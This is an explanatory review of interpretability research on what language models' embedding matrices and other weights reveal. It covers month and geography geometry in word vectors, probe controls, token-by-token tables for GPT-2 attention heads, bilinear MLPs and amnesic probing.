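Each row is the row above shifted by one place. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of any matrix with this shifted pattern are waves around the cycle. The constant wave (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.9, but subtracting the mean removes it. The two waves that go up and down once a year, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), have eigenvalue 0.9. The wave that alternates from season to season, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.3.

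Word2vec-like training approximately finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The two yearly waves give winter the coordinates (0.67, 0), spring (0, 0.67), summer (−0.67, 0) and autumn (0, −0.67), which lie on a circle in calendar order. The alternating wave raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers have also seen this saddle in the months.

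Years have a similar symmetry, but they do not wrap around. The slowest wave runs from one end of the period to the other and the next one bends in the middle, so together they trace an open curve. A weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover the year from such vectors.

Karkada and colleagues proved these results for word-embedding models, assuming that the symmetry holds and that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the table of associations. They then checked the symmetry in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. The association between two months, or between two years, fell roughly exponentially as the time between them grew. Factorising the Wikipedia table produced word vectors with the predicted shapes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia's many articles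 about those wars disturb the symmetry.

Their evidence from large models is weaker support for a claim about embedding matrices. In Gemma 2 2B, they found the same shapes in activations, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits, so its embedding matrix has no row for 1776, and a curve of years can form only in the layers. The layers also use context to correct the circle of months. When they gave the model month names alone, "May" stayed out of place in every layer, since it is also a common verb, but this distortion faded with the longer prompt.

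They also changed the Wikipedia table so that months appeared to occur together only as often as chance would predict. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The geometric relation between two tokens can therefore come entirely from how often each occurs with other tokens.

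### Places and dates without layers

If word counts produce so much structure, finding the same structure in a large model may show little about its layers. The best-tested case is geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They trained linear probes to predict the places' coordinates and the figures' years of death from the activations at the last token of each name, then tested the probes on other names. On the largest model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for coordinates and 0.84 for years of death, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

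The two researchers asked whether such models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or a more coherent representation of the world, and took their results as evidence for the latter. They did not test plain word vectors on the same names, although others had already found geographic information in such vectors. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from word counts in 2009, and in 2021 Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 no better than word2vec at predicting cities' coordinates.

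Barenholtz (2026) made the missing comparison in *World Properties without World Models*. The study used the same names and training/test split as Gurnee and Tegmark, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. It also probed the static embeddings of Llama-2-7B.

| What the probe receives | R² for latitude / longitude | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 |
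| Word2vec word vectors | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B static embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B activations at layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The correct country or century, and nothing else | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 |

A linear probe can thus recover about as much geographic information from Llama's embedding matrix as from plain word vectors. This information seems to come from patterns of word use in the training text. In GloVe, the names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and the names of places farther west have vectors closer to those of American universities.

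The layers add a lot, but mostly by sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. The last row shows that this sorting alone would give a nearly perfect score. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe. Gurnee and Tegmark had already noted that a probe could build a good map from separate features for each country.

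Part of Llama's advantage also comes from identifying what a name refers to. Barenholtz tested word2vec-like vectors trained on Wikipedia with one vector for each article, so two people who share a name have different vectors. On the names with such a vector, the Wikipedia vectors scored 0.79 for each coordinate and 0.80 for year of death. Llama scored 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death. This comparison favours the Wikipedia vectors, because Llama has to infer the right person or place from the name. Even so, Llama's median error was much smaller, at 758 kilometres compared with 2,448.

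A probe that has learned a real map should also work on regions left out of its training. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, their probes did worse but still clearly better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions from every set of vectors, including Llama's activations, were worse than guessing the average location.

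These results suggest a control for any claim that a model's layers compute some structure: first look for the structure in word vectors made without layers. If it is already there, finding it in the model does not show that the layers compute it. They still might, since a model could compute something that can also be recovered from word counts. If the model scores higher than the word vectors, the difference may be partly due to the amount of training text, since GloVe's vectors came from 6 billion tokens and Llama-2's from about 2 trillion.

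### Different models trained on the same text

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, removed this difference by training several kinds of model on the same 10 billion tokens. They studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, each a single token. In every model, the embeddings contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The frequencies of the numbers in the text have the same patterns, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

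They then tested whether a linear probe could predict a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, trained with the Muon optimiser | 85.4 |
| Transformer, trained with the AdamW optimiser | 72.1 |
| Word2vec | 29.3 |
| Factorised table of positive PMI | 27.1 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | near 0 |

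The training text was the same in every row, so the text alone does not determine the geometry. The transformer's embeddings contain much more information about last digits than word2vec's do, and changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also makes a difference. Here the word-vector control identifies structure that depends on how the model learns.

Fu and colleagues trained another transformer after replacing every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the numbers' overall frequencies. The repeating patterns remained, but the probe did no better than chance. When they instead replaced the numbers in one passage with those from another, which kept the sequences of numbers intact but separated them from their surrounding words, the probe's score fell from 85.4 to 28.8. Much of the information about last digits therefore came from the words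 that surround particular numbers.

Training on arithmetic can also produce this structure. Transformers trained only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits developed embeddings from which a probe could read the last digit almost perfectly. Someone who found this structure in an unfamiliar model could not tell from the matrix alone whether it came from ordinary text or from arithmetic.

### Relations that no training example states

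A model may use a pattern in its embeddings even if the training text fully explains that pattern. For example, the circle of months may come from word counts, but a model could still compute "five months after November" by moving around that circle.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) challenge the view more directly in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained transformers from scratch on an artificial network of up to 50,000 nodes, in which many separate paths lead outward from a central node. In some training examples, the model was given a node and had to predict one of its neighbours. Together, these examples covered every link. In others, it was given the node at the end of a path and had to predict the first step towards it from the centre. They trained on 75% of the paths and tested on the rest, for which the training data included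 the individual links but never the whole path. The transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on paths of up to ten steps.

This is surprising if a model stores each link separately and gives the nodes arbitrary vectors. It would then have to follow the links back one by one, and learning to chain ten lookups when trained only on the final answer should be extremely hard. But the vector for the end of a path was closer to the vector for its first node than to those for the first nodes of other paths, so the model could use an easier method and choose the nearest candidate. In a smaller supporting experiment, models with frozen embeddings failed at the task.

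The same geometry appeared when the researchers trained the model only on single links. No training example contained both the first and last nodes of a path, and the two nodes shared no neighbours, so their closeness must have come from the chain of links between them.

To find out how, the researchers trained a much simpler model on the links of small networks. Like word2vec, it has no layers, and it uses one table for both input and output. Its geometry was cleaner than the transformer's, and its vectors followed the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, much as the vectors for months follow the leading eigenvectors of a table of word associations. If a matrix A has a 1 for every link and a 0 elsewhere, A² counts the two-step routes between nodes, A³ the three-step routes, and so on. All these powers share the eigenvectors of A, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues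 dominate the higher powers. A model that keeps mainly these directions therefore captures relations between distant nodes, even though it has learned only from neighbouring ones.

It remains unclear why a transformer develops this geometry when it could use a lookup table instead. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the same training could fit small networks with frozen, arbitrary embeddings and one trainable layer. The lookup solution formed in about two training steps, while the geometric one took about 100. The two solutions are about equally compact for networks like these. The geometry also appeared without weight decay or other settings that might discourage a lookup table.

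These experiments refute the strictest form of the view, in which two vectors are close only if the tokens occurred together or shared neighbours. They are consistent with a broader form, in which training derives the geometry from the whole pattern of associations in the text. Every distant relation follows from the links, and a model without layers learns such relations more cleanly than a transformer does. But the broader form must also account for the training process, because the same links are compatible with arbitrary embeddings. The experiments also used artificial networks, and the results may differ for natural text.

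The results also limit what one can infer about the text from the geometry. In transformers with separate input and output tables, directly linked nodes sometimes had very low or negative cosine similarity, while nodes two links apart were close together. In such a model, two tokens can have dissimilar vectors even though they constantly appear side by side in the training text.

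## The case for reading the other weights as well

Some researchers agree that one can study a model without running it, but they think the embedding matrix is of limited use by itself. They use it to interpret the other weights. For example, the query matrix of an attention head is a block of unlabeled numbers, but multiplying the head's weights by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a readable table whose rows and columns are tokens.

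### A model with no layers

If the layers did nothing, a case Elhage and colleagues consider, the whole model would be the product of U and E. This product is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. At best, it holds bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another.

With tied embeddings, the embedding matrix alone can't accurately reproduce how often one token follows another in English. The score for "Obama" after "Barack" is the dot product of the two tokens' vectors, and so is the score for "Barack" after "Obama". The two probabilities can still differ, because softmax divides the exponentiated scores after each token by their own total, but only to a limited extent. For example, the probabilities of going from "New" to "York", from "York" to "City" and from "City" back to "New" must have the same product as the probabilities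 for the reverse loop, because both products depend on the same three scores and the same three totals. In English text, the two products can differ.

In its study of GPT-2 small, a tied model, Redwood Research tested this zero-layer version without the position vectors. For almost every token, the highest-scoring next token was the same token again. This always happens when all vectors are equally long, because each vector then has its largest dot product with itself. The exceptions were tokens whose vectors are nearly parallel to another token's longer vector. For example, some words with a leading space produced the same word without the space, which has a longer vector. In many other cases, the longer vector belonged to "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", a string from the code of shopping websites.

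Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so GPT-2's layers must outweigh this part of the calculation. Learning how GPT-2 predicts text therefore requires reading the layers' weights too.

### Attention heads as pairs of tables

In the first layer, attention works directly on the token vectors, if one leaves aside positions and normalisation. Let e_a be token a's row in E and u_c be token c's row in U. When a is the current token and b is an earlier one, the query is e_a W_Q and the key is e_b W_K, so the attention score is

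e_a W_Q W_Kᵀ e_bᵀ.

Calculating this for every pair of tokens gives the table E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ, which lists how strongly each token attends to every other token.

A second table describes what the head writes. If the head attends to b, it computes the value e_b W_V and converts it back to the full width with an output matrix W_O. In a one-layer model the result goes straight to the scoring step. For each unit of attention, it changes the logit of token c by

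e_b W_V W_O u_cᵀ,

and the table for all pairs is E W_V W_O Uᵀ. Unlike a cosine between two rows of E, an entry in either table is a number that enters the model's own calculation.

For a one-layer model without feed-forward stages, normalisation or position information, these tables describe the whole computation. The logit of c is its score in the zero-layer table plus a contribution from each head. Each contribution is the average of c's scores in that head's second table over the earlier tokens, weighted by attention.

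Elhage and colleagues trained small attention-only models and looked for large entries in their tables. They found that most heads copy, which means that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. The tables also explained some mistakes. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the first table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the second links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither covers all three words at once. Someone reading the weights can therefore predict errors that would be hard to guess from a list of the model's successes.

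The tables are very large, however. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, and every head has two tables. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database. They understand the algorithm, but nobody can hold everything in the tables in mind.

### Extending the dictionary to deeper layers

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2's feed-forward stages and to its later layers, which receive vectors that no longer belong to single tokens.

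A feed-forward stage consists of many neurons, each with an input vector k and an output vector v. The neuron takes the dot product of k with the incoming vector, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies v by the result, and adds this to the position's vector. Comparing k with every row of E gives a list of the tokens that would activate the neuron most. Comparing v with every row of U gives a list of the tokens it makes more likely. Because the nonlinear function is applied between these two steps, the lists do not combine into one table for the whole stage.

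For deeper layers, let x be any vector inside a tied model. Its dot products with all rows of E form a list of token scores, s_x = xEᵀ. As long as E has at least as many independent rows as dimensions, there is a matrix R with EᵀR = I, the identity matrix, so s_x R gives back x. An attention score between two vectors x and y is then

x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ = s_x (R W_Q W_Kᵀ Rᵀ) s_yᵀ.

The part in brackets is again a token-by-token table. It shows how a head in any layer would combine two lists of token scores.

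This identity holds for almost any embedding matrix, even a random one, so it is not evidence that the layers work with tokens. The method also works only if a vector from the middle of the network means roughly what its highest-scoring tokens suggest. Earlier researchers had found that such token lists often make sense in GPT-2. But Elhage and colleagues observed that token vectors in wide models mainly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the others free for the layers to pass information to one another. That information may not correspond well to any token.

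### What the tables for GPT-2 leave out

Dar and colleagues use E in place of R. This would be correct, up to a constant factor, if the columns of E were uncorrelated and equally large, which is roughly true of a random matrix but not of a trained one. They use E because a list of 50,000 scores is too long to read, so they keep only the highest ones, and an exact inverse works badly on shortened lists. In one test they kept the 1,000 largest entries of each list and measured how well the shortened lists reproduced the dot products of random vectors. Agreement was 0.83 with E and 0.10 with the standard exact inverse, though the exact inverse did better when they kept many more entries. Using E also makes the problem of the free dimensions worse, because it shrinks any direction in which the token vectors vary little.

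They also ignore biases and normalisation, on the grounds that normalisation changes a vector's size but not its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation does preserve direction, but subtracting the mean and applying the gains can both change it. For example, a table without gains would understate the effect of channel 138, the possible frequency signal in GPT-2 small. Multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weights fixes this, but the division remains, and the divisor depends on the input.

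Many of the resulting tables are still readable. In GPT-2 medium, one head's strongest pairs match the start of a name with the whole name ("Hug" and "Hughes"). Another head pairs a first letter with the end of a word ("G" and "vernment"), and a third pairs Indian cities with their states. The researchers picked these heads by hand from the model's 384, so the examples do not show what share of heads is readable. They also printed the token lists of feed-forward neurons whose two lists shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. Only about 5% of neurons met this condition.

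Their other experiments involved less selection:

- They ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews. The top tokens of the most active weight vectors overlapped more with those of the layer's actual output than with those of a randomly chosen output.
- They trained the last three layers of GPT-2 small to judge whether reviews were positive. The changes in the weights often corresponded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", except in the two groups of weights that write to the position's vector.
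- They compared versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting values. After translation into token scores, the weights of each layer in one version tended to match the same layer in another. Without translation, the matches looked random.
- They fed vectors from GPT-2 medium into the retrained layers of GPT-2 small, using the two embedding matrices to translate. With 3 of 11 random seeds, the combined model judged about 70% of reviews correctly. The others did not clearly beat the 50% expected by chance.

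The comparison of BERT models is the best evidence that the dictionary captures something general, since the researchers did not choose which layers should match. The layers matched even though the theory does not allow for the nonlinear stage before BERT's output table. But matching layers is a coarse test. It shows that the translated weights carry enough information to tell layers apart, and they could do that while misrepresenting much of what each layer computes. Most of the combined models failed, which suggests that the translation does lose a good deal.

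### An exact account of GPT-2's first attention layer

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, covered less of the model but kept the normalisation. They studied detokenisation in GPT-2 small, the process by which the model recombines words that its tokeniser has split, such as "sapiens" (" sap" and "iens"). Researchers believe this happens mainly in the early layers.

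The vector that enters the first attention layer is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. The researchers multiplied the mean subtraction and the gains into the head's weights, which is exact, and kept the division by the standard deviation σ. They also dropped a term that is the same for all earlier tokens, because softmax ignores any constant added to every score. If W stands for the combined query and key weights and b for what remains of the biases, the score that the token at position i gives to an earlier token at position j is

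(e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / (σ_i σ_j) + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ / σ_j.

Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms.

| Numerator of the term | Depends on | Effect in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| e_i W e_jᵀ | both tokens | links parts of words in some heads and identical tokens in others |
| p_i W p_jᵀ | both positions | rises and falls in waves, and is high for nearby tokens |
| b p_jᵀ | the earlier position | rises towards the current token |
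| b e_jᵀ | the earlier token | is lower for common tokens in several heads |
| e_i W p_jᵀ | current token, earlier position | contributes less |
| p_i W e_jᵀ | current position, earlier token | contributes less |

The first term contains the clearest sign of detokenisation. Kamoda and colleagues computed it for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens, with "iens" as the current token. " sap" came first in heads 4 and 7, and "Al", which makes "Aliens", came second in head 7. For " Jackson", the top tokens in head 7 were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

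To test whether such examples were typical, they counted pairs of adjacent tokens in OpenWebText, the public imitation of GPT-2's training data. For each current token, they measured how well a head's scores picked out the tokens that usually come just before it. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a preceding token drawn from real text scores higher than one drawn at random from the vocabulary. It is 0.5 for uninformative scores and 1 for perfect ones. Head 7 averaged 0.88 over all current tokens and head 11 averaged 0.81, while head 1 averaged only 0.40. Head 1 gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, which doesn't help join "sap" to "iens". Head 5 had the lowest average, 0.29, so it tends to score the usual preceding tokens below the rest of the vocabulary.

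Detokenisation also requires attention to nearby tokens. The two terms that depend only on position provide this, because their sum is largest close to the current token. When the researchers ran GPT-2 on real text, head 7's average attention matched this pattern. Head 1's did not, which they attribute to its much larger token-to-token scores. A correct reading of one term can therefore be misleading about the head as a whole, and which term dominates may depend on the text.

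The fourth term offers evidence on whether GPT-2 uses the frequency information stored in its embedding matrix, which the matrix alone could not show. In head 7, this term had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so the head gives common tokens less attention, other things being equal. The signal is probably not the vector's length, which normalisation largely removes, and the analysis does not show whether it comes from channel 138. The analysis does show a specific calculation through which properties related to frequency affect attention.

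An analysis that ignored normalisation would underestimate how much attention the first token in a text can receive. That token's position vector has an exceptionally large variance. The other weights would give the token a strongly negative score, but normalisation divides by a large σ and brings the score close to zero, so the token can receive much more attention.

### Why the split stops after one layer

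The six terms are exact because each input vector to GPT-2's first layer depends only on its token and position. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible vectors. From the second layer on, the input also depends on the rest of the text.

Even without feed-forward stages and normalisation, the vector entering the second layer is a sum of 13 parts: the original vector and the outputs of 12 heads. An attention score between two such vectors therefore has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Only one depends solely on the two tokens and their positions, while the others also depend on which tokens the first layer attended to, and therefore on the particular text. GPT-2 also has a feed-forward stage between the two attention layers, whose nonlinear function prevents the sum from splitting into separate terms for each part.

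Even the first-layer analysis has to change for some other models. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no biases in these weights, so two of the six terms vanish, and they use rotations instead of position vectors. Kamoda and colleagues also have not found where GPT-2 switches off recombining for words that have a single token and so don't need it.

### The limit is tractability

The objection that the embedding matrix gives no information about F does not apply to someone who has all the weights. The weights and the architecture together fully specify the computation, and so determine the model's output for every text. Someone with enough time could work out the output for a given text by hand, but this would amount to running the model. Reading the weights is useful only if it supports conclusions about many inputs with less work than running the model on each.

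The weights also do not specify which texts people will give the model, so a claim about what a head usually does needs some assumption about the inputs. This is why Kamoda and colleagues had to count word pairs. Recent methods deal with tractability in different ways, and some partly give up the aim of not running the model.

One approach is to change the architecture. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), the feed-forward stages have no nonlinear function applied to each neuron. They multiply two linear functions of the input instead. The effect on any chosen output direction is then xᵀQx, where the matrix Q comes from the weights alone, and its eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i turn it into a sum of squares:

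xᵀQx = Σ λ_i (v_i · x)².

Suppose the input has one number n for negation and another number m for negative sentiment, and the output is their product. Since nm = ¼(n + m)² − ¼(n − m)², two eigenvectors are enough to compute it, one with a positive eigenvalue and one with a negative eigenvalue. If only one input is present, the squares cancel. Pearce and colleagues found nearly this structure in a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories. One of its output features makes words such as "good" more likely after a negation like "not". Two eigenvalues of that feature's matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

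The researchers chose that example by hand, but they also tested many features in models of up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on the inputs where the feature was active. To find meaningful features, however, they had to run the model and train sparse autoencoders on its activations. They needed no inputs for small image classifiers, where the output classes supply the directions. The earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) fully decomposes a deep bilinear model without attention, but describes the method as likely to need improvement before it works on large models.

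Few existing models are bilinear. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing its nonlinear function during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss (prediction error) ended about 0.05 higher than after the same training without conversion. They did not interpret the converted model.

A second approach is to look for better units than heads and neurons. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into pieces, each the product of two vectors. They trained the pieces to add up to the original weights, with only a few mattering for any given token. Of 9,972 pieces in use, an average of 205 mattered at each position. Many of the pieces in the attention layers span several heads, so tables for single heads, like those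 of Elhage, Dar and Kamoda, may divide one computation into parts that make little sense separately.

The method splits the weights into pieces, but it finds those pieces by running the model on text many times. It also leaves out the embedding matrix, which holds more than half of this model's parameters. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces in place, but rose to between 2.94 and 3.02 when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that mattered. A loss of 2.94 is about what the original model had after 12% of its training. The explanation also failed when an optimiser spent 160 steps or more searching for harmful ways to remove the supposedly unimportant pieces. Still, the researchers understood some of the pieces well enough to change the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

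A third approach is to prove facts about a model from its weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer models, each with about 8,300 parameters, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model's attention table gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the number below it, and its second table copies whatever the head attends to. The researchers used this explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, assuming the worst about everything it leaves out.

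| Basis of the proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the tables separately and check each exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Reading the weights reduced the work by a factor of about four million and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general test of explanations, because an inaccurate explanation gives a weak guarantee and an overly complicated one gives a long proof.

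The same experiment shows why the approach is hard to extend. Each part of a model contains small irregularities that the explanation does not account for. In practice they may mostly cancel, but a proof has to hold even if they add up in the most harmful way. Even in models with a single layer and a single attention head, Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors compound from one component to the next until the guarantee is worthless.

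## The case that claims about computation need a running model

The embedding matrix leaves out F, the part of the model between the two tables, which does most of the computing. Some researchers therefore argue that a claim about what a model computes needs evidence from running the model.

### One matrix, almost any function

Suppose that no two rows of E are identical. The vectors that enter F then show exactly which tokens the text contains. Let g be any rule that assigns a final vector to each text, and let E⁻¹ stand for looking up which token a row belongs to. If

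F = g ∘ E⁻¹,

then F ∘ E = g, so the model follows the rule g. This works whatever the lengths, angles and clusters in E are, and it works equally well for a table of random numbers. The output matrix does exclude some predictions, because every list of logits has to come from a final vector with a limited number of entries. In a tied model E has the same effect, but only because it also serves as U.

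For example, suppose a tied model has two tokens, "left" with embedding (1, 0.1) and "right" with embedding (1, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, which might suggest that the model treats them alike. Let F be a simple function of the current token's vector (x, y).

| F turns (x, y) into | Prediction after "left" | Prediction after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 250y) | "left", 99.3% | "right", 99.3% |
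| (0, −250y) | "right", 99.3% | "left", 99.3% |
| (x, 0) | 50% each | 50% each |

One model repeats the token, one gives its opposite, and one ignores the difference between the two. All three have the same embedding matrix.

A real transformer has a limited number of weights, so it can't follow every possible rule, but it can still follow a great many. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proved that a transformer can memorise an arbitrary label for each of N texts with a number of parameters that grows only about as fast as √N. The proof assumes that no token vector is longer than some fixed length and that different vectors are at least some fixed distance apart. It constructs suitable weights but does not show that training would find them.

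Kajitsuka and Sato cite a result that, in simpler networks without attention, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N if the inputs are extremely close together. The geometry of E can therefore affect how large F has to be, even when it does not restrict what F can do.

Identical rows are the exception, because every F treats two identical vectors the same way. F can still treat similar rows very differently by magnifying a small difference between them, as it does in the first two models in the table.

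### What training adds

One reply is that F isn't chosen at random. Training adjusts E and F together, so the geometry of E may be evidence about F, though not proof.

The rule for updating E supports this reply. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, write the average change in a token's row w as

dw/dt = average of (∂f/∂w)ᵀ (y − p),

where p is the model's list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with a 1 for the correct answer and a 0 for everything else. The difference y − p is the prediction error. The term ∂f/∂w measures how much each logit would change if the row changed, and this depends on F. Each update to E therefore carries some information about F as it was at that moment.

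Yao and colleagues found that embeddings come to reflect simple statistics before complicated ones. In a model trained on addition, the vectors for numbers first formed a smooth line in numerical order. This reflects how each number on its own relates to the answer, since larger numbers tend to give larger sums. Later, the vectors for odd numbers separated from those for even numbers. Whether a sum is odd depends on both numbers, so this pattern can only come from combinations of tokens. The mathematical explanation assumes very small starting values and training with infinitely small steps, though the researchers also tested their hypotheses on a real language model's training run.

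*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) reports a similar result for small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. After one training step, each token's embedding aligns with the model's output vector to a degree that depends on how often the token occurs in each kind of review. A researcher needs both E and the output vector to see this alignment.

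The geometry can also influence what F learns. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small stayed below 60% accuracy when trained on addition from random starting values. It reached 100% when it was given a pre-trained model's number embeddings, which were kept fixed while all the other layers were trained from scratch. The pre-trained embeddings contain patterns that repeat at regular intervals along the number line, and the new layers learned to use them.

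Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and output matrix of two-layer transformers. With vectors of 1,024 entries, these models reached 100% accuracy on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether brackets balance. With 16 entries, accuracy on the addition task was 27%.

Everything these models learned is in their embedding and output matrices, but someone with only those matrices could not work out what the models compute, because training fitted the matrices to one particular set of random layers. Zhong and Andreas go further and warn that inspecting parameter matrices without studying behaviour on natural data may be a fundamentally limited way to understand what a model has learned. Embeddings also store arbitrary facts poorly when the layers cannot adapt. On a task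 of memorising random associations, a model with frozen layers got 5% right, compared with 81% for a fully trained one.

So the reply is correct that the embedding matrix can be evidence about what the model computes, but this requires assuming that models that compute in a certain way are more likely to have the geometry in question than models that don't. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely they are to have it.

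Suppose that half of all models count forward through the months by moving around a circle, and that 90% of those models have a circle of months in E. Finding a circle then raises the probability that a model counts this way from 50% to 90% if only 10% of the other models have one, but only to 53% if 80% of them do. These numbers are invented, but Karkada and colleagues found the circle in word vectors made without any layers, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

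To estimate the actual numbers, researchers need a set of models whose algorithms they already know, such as some small models trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face). They can't learn those algorithms from the embedding matrix E alone, so they have to run the models or read the rest of their weights to support the linking assumption.

### Encoded or used

Similar problems arise for vectors from any part of a model, since a probe can detect a property that the model never uses. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers proposed three tests that address different parts of this problem. They studied ELMo and BERT, which are now mainly of historical interest.

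The earliest of these tests checks whether a probe's score reflects the vectors or the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this "control task" only by memorising each word's label. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. On vectors from ELMo, a recurrent network, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the random labels, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

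*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks do not resemble natural language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same control label. Testing the probe on held-out tokens is a simpler safeguard for an embedding matrix, where each token has only one row. Neither control tasks nor held-out tokens show that the model uses the property the probe predicts.

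Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing the property and running the rest of the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's final vectors and deleted the directions it relied on. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because deleting any directions might do damage, they also deleted an equal number of random ones for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

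| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

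Elazar and colleagues deleted information about each of six properties from BERT and measured how much its predictions worsened. The damage did not correlate with how accurately a probe could detect the property. For example, a probe could easily detect where phrases began, yet deleting this information did not make the predictions worse. Deleting part-of-speech information made them much worse.

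Such a result applies only to the part of the model after the deletion. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The effect also depends on the input. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, deleting phrase starts lowered its accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and may also remove correlated properties.

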